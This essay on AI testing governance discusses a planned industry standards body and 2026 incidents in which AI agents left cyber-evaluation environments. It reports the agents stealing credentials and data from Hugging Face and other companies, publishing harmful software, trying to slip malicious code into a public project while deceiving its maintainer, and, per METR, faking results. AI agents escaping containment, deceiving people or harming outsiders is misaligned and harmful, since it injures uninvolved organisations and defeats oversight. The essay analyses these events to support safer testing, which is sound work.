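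OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The companies are modelling it on a US financial regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other known details come from unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight.

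The planned body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, it would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should keep their earlier safety promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some thought CAISI had too few resources for the growing workload and wanted to supplement the tests CAISI already runs.

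Accrediting auditors would probably save more work than creating another testing team. If several labs and governments accepted the same accredited auditors, those auditors would not have to negotiate access and prove their qualifications each time. Another testing team would add to the reported overlap between CAISI and a newer group within the US government.

Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to their industry's regulator, which is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan lacks both compulsory membership and federal oversight, and a lab could presumably leave a purely voluntary body when a standard became inconvenient. The unnamed sources also said that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment at first, though the body might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some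 people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards.

Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that labs could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and that people might see this as "moat digging". His concern applies most to agreements on how fast to develop or release models, because these could directly reduce competition. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen carries much less of that risk, and publishing a standard that any developer can use carries even less.

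## Who bears the harm when a test reaches outside its facility?

Testing models for hacking ability can make people in many countries safer, but in 2026 some of these tests harmed outsiders. AI agents left their test environments and attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part, and at least two of those organisations had not noticed. The organisations had to secure their systems and work out what the agents had taken, while the labs and testers kept the results.

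Testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so outsiders depended mainly on containment, the measures that keep an agent inside its test.

### Who was harmed, and when they found out

The most serious breach started in OpenAI's evaluation environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

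That announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the following day. In one, Claude obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

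AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

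| Model or tester | Date of the activity | Who ran the test environment | Who was affected | When they learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face; limited effects on other companies' users | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI made contact about it on 20 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Irregular | Three organisations in the first count | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
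| Google | May | Irregular | Three companies | No date published |
| Meta | No date published | Irregular | One company | No date published |
| OpenAI, in a separate case | No date published | Irregular | One website | By 4 August |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI | A software maintainer and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code | Before AISI published its report on 4 August |

### One contractor, four labs

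Irregular, the security company that later helped OpenAI examine GPT-6 Astra, ran the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases and in one of OpenAI's. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed these breaches were all part of the same issue. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. That appears to be a mistake, because OpenAI's technical report places the breach in OpenAI's internal environment and OpenAI (2026) describes the Irregular case as separate.

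Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company turned out to share its name with a real domain. Anthropic's account suggests a wider fault, because its three incidents involved three different scenarios and only one depended on a shared name. All three machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic had believed they were not, and it attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Better names would therefore have prevented only some of the breaches.

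Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, raised a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several breaches a single incident. Irregular has not published a total count, but it says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a programme of 10,000 simulations would have a 63 percent chance of at least one incident.

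Sharing a contractor still makes economic sense because the users split the cost of building each environment, as governments do when they share tests. Anthropic also values outside partners because they provide more varied tests than it could build alone.

When labs share an environment, one fault can affect all of them. Suppose each environment has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden fault. If four labs build separately, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one has a fault, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. If they share one environment, there is a 10 percent chance that all four are affected. The average number of labs affected is 0.4 either way, but sharing makes the worst case much more likely.

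Sharing can also help labs find a fault sooner. If each lab has a 20 percent chance of noticing a fault in a given month, a fault in its own environment lasts five months on average. Four labs using the same environment would find it in about 1.7 months, as long as they look independently and the first to notice tells the others. Something like this happened in late July, when Anthropic notified Irregular on the 27th, and Irregular notified OpenAI on the 29th and the other developers at around the same time. But the earliest Anthropic incidents date from April, so neither the contractor nor its customers noticed for about three months.

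A lab could keep most of the savings by using a second contractor for some of its tests. That contractor could also take on work if the first had to stop, as Irregular did when it paused the affected evaluations.

### Why victims waited

Most of the delay in notifying those affected came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. It notified them on 27 July, at least 88 days after the earliest incidents but only three days after it had identified all three. Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find the incidents in records it already had, so looking earlier would have taken little effort.

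Notice came even later in a case involving the Australian government. An OpenAI agent reached one of the government's portals in June, OpenAI learned of this in August, and it told the government on 10 September. That was at least 72 days after the agent reached the portal and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

A separate evaluation facility in Australia would not have solved this. An agent on the internet can reach a portal in Canberra from a machine in any country, and an Australian testing institute cannot see what happens on an American lab's machines. If every country ran its own high-risk tests, there would also be more facilities whose weakness could put everyone at risk, as in the weakest-link case. A national facility can help its own government learn of an incident sooner. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident, according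 to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and told OpenAI six days later.

### Common containment standards

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. They cover strict limits on network access, ways to stop an agent quickly, and a risk assessment before work starts, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

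The American document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. Sharing these definitions would let testers compare cases, but they could disagree about what counts as "uninstructed". Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target and placed no limits on where it could look. The company regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A company that took this view might decide it had no control incident to report, although the definition also covers implicit limits. A standard meant to protect outsiders should count any breach of a real system, whatever the agent believed.

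Testers pay for better containment and presumably pass some of the cost on to labs. Containment also makes their tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

There is reasonable evidence that basic controls would have prevented the Irregular breaches, because the agents simply used a connection that should have been closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four Anthropic incidents happened in one partner's environments. Anthropic found no other cases of similar or greater severity in its scan, which suggests that containment held better elsewhere.

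OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and found previously unknown weaknesses along the way. Researchers who examined the incident think better security controls alone will not prevent others like it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A common standard could therefore prevent careless failures while giving false confidence about more capable agents, unless testers also monitor each run and can stop it.

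### Checks before a test starts

An outside inspector could check an environment before a dangerous test begins. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company found on 5 July that agents had compromised a service inside its research environment. It made repairs over two days and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. An inspector with the power to delay the restart might have asked for evidence that the repairs were sufficient. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

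The lab would pay the inspector's fee and bear the delay. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, so a one-day inspection would add a third to a half to that time. Labs could reduce the delay by having inspectors approve an environment once and then running automatic checks before each test. Some rechecking is necessary because, as Irregular points out, somebody can register a test's fictional domain after the test is built.

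No direct evidence yet shows how many accidents such inspections would prevent. A router fault in AISI's Zero Energy network went undetected even though two outside partners were involved, so inspectors would miss some problems. But they could have caught an open internet connection with a simple test.

Reviews after an accident are more developed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the earlier warning signs were outside their assignment. METR's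 later agreement with Anthropic gives it wider access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. AISI also plans to use METR for its own review. If everyone relies on METR for investigations, its blind spots will be shared as widely as Irregular's faulty environment was, so labs and governments would be safer with several qualified reviewers.

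### Duties to notify

Giving notice takes staff time and, more importantly, embarrasses the lab or tester, while the victim gains the chance to limit the damage, so the company has some reason to wait. A legal deadline would correct that, but it has to apply to the right company. The EU's data-protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator. That duty applies mainly to the organisation that held the data, which may not know that an agent has taken it. A rule for AI tests would have to require the lab or contractor to tell the victim.

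A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference at Anthropic, which took about that long to give notice after finding the breaches, but it would have warned Australia's government at least a week earlier. To shorten the wait at Anthropic, the law would also have had to make testers examine their records promptly.

Google told the Guardian, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that it saw no need for public disclosure because Gemini had not damaged the three companies. Google had made sure the companies knew, and Irregular had already told the other labs. Publicity can also draw attention to a victim that has not finished its repairs. These are fair reasons to delay disclosure, but weaker reasons to withhold it altogether. Anthropic began the search that exposed Irregular's fault only after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, which is the best available evidence that disclosure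 prevents harm elsewhere. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the public learned of the Irregular breaches in stages, with Google last.

### Incident channels between states

An incident channel is an agreed way for governments to contact one another quickly. The United States announced one with China in September 2026. It could be most useful if an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese government system, or the reverse. The target would see an intrusion from its rival's territory and might take it for an attack. An early explanation could prevent retaliation, but a government caught spying might also claim that the intrusion was a test accident. A government reporting a real accident would therefore probably have to share records of the test to be believed, and those records could reveal what the model can do.

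Running a channel costs governments little money, but they also have to give up information, which is a bigger drawback. This channel is too new for anyone to judge its effect, and it would not have helped Australia, because OpenAI took weeks to pass on what it knew. An international channel works only if companies also have a duty to tell their own government. The American practices include notifying government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but they are voluntary.

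An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes a common record that countries could exchange after incidents and near-misses. It would list the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and the effects. The testing network could adopt this record without a treaty. A partner could learn that a type of environment had failed without receiving the secret test questions or instructions for repeating the attack.

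Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued before the July incidents that durable international governance of AI might emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing was clearly worse than coordinating. The autumn's measures partly fit that prediction. Governments acted within months, but mostly through voluntary guidance and a promise to talk. The breaches may have been too small to prompt stronger measures.

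### Liability and insurance

Making testers pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a breach would cost outsiders $5 million, and a $250,000 inspection would reduce the chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent. The inspection would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs. A tester liable for all the damages would therefore have a financial reason to buy it, while a tester liable for none would have no financial reason apart from protecting its reputation.

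The law does not yet settle who would pay. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent to gain access, so they fit these accidents poorly. A victim could more plausibly claim that a lab or contractor was careless. The Record found it unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations, and none of the companies had said whether victims were considering legal action.

The contractor could have prevented the Irregular breaches by closing the connection, and the lab could have prevented them by reading its records. Dividing the damages between them need not weaken their incentive to prevent breaches, because they have a contract and can agree to share the cost of an inspection. The victims are not part of that contract, so the law needs to ensure that the lab and contractor together pay for the full harm.

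A contractor may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Irregular was valued at $450 million when it raised funds in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. It could not fully pay for an accident that caused a billion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it less reason to be careful than the danger warrants. Governments could hold the lab responsible for the rest, or require insurance before a high-risk test.

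In the example, an insurer charging exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $500,000 without the inspection and $100,000 with it. The tester would save money by having the inspection, and the insurer would have a reason to check that it was done well. Real insurers would struggle to set the price because they have few past cases. The companies' reports describe credentials, databases and affected systems but don't estimate what the breaches cost the victims. A fault at a shared contractor could also produce claims against several insured labs at once.

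Nuclear power offers a precedent for handling harm that crosses borders. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a plant pays for an accident whether or not it was careless, up to a limit, and must hold insurance. Victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. A similar rule for AI testing could treat the lab as the operator, since the lab chooses the contractor and decides whether to turn off the safeguards. The precedent is weak evidence of how well such a system would cope with a disaster, because neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima fell under these conventions.

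### The cost of stopping tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. AISI paused its most dangerous ones after its own incident and resumed most evaluation work about two months later. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also records a temporary halt to training at Anthropic.

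A pause in outside testing prevents further accidents in the tests that stop. However, the lab loses sales if it delays its next model until testing resumes, and if it releases the model anyway, the public bears the risk of dangers that nobody has measured. A pause in outside testing should therefore come with a delay in release, at least for models likely to pose the danger in question.

The lasting benefit of a pause depends on what changes before work restarts. AISI set three conditions for resuming: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI met them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre before it resumed. Setting conditions is better than waiting for a fixed period, although AISI judged for itself that it had met them. Outside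 partners must now meet Anthropic's own requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

Labs might respond to the Irregular breaches by bringing more tests in-house, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) gives them some reason to consider it. Outsiders would then have less independent information and would not necessarily be safer, since the Hugging Face breach began inside a lab's own facility. For some questions, testers can instead simulate every computer an agent meets, as AISI did when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack forbidden targets. Such a test is less realistic, but if the agent attacks a simulated company, there is nobody outside the facility to notify or compensate.
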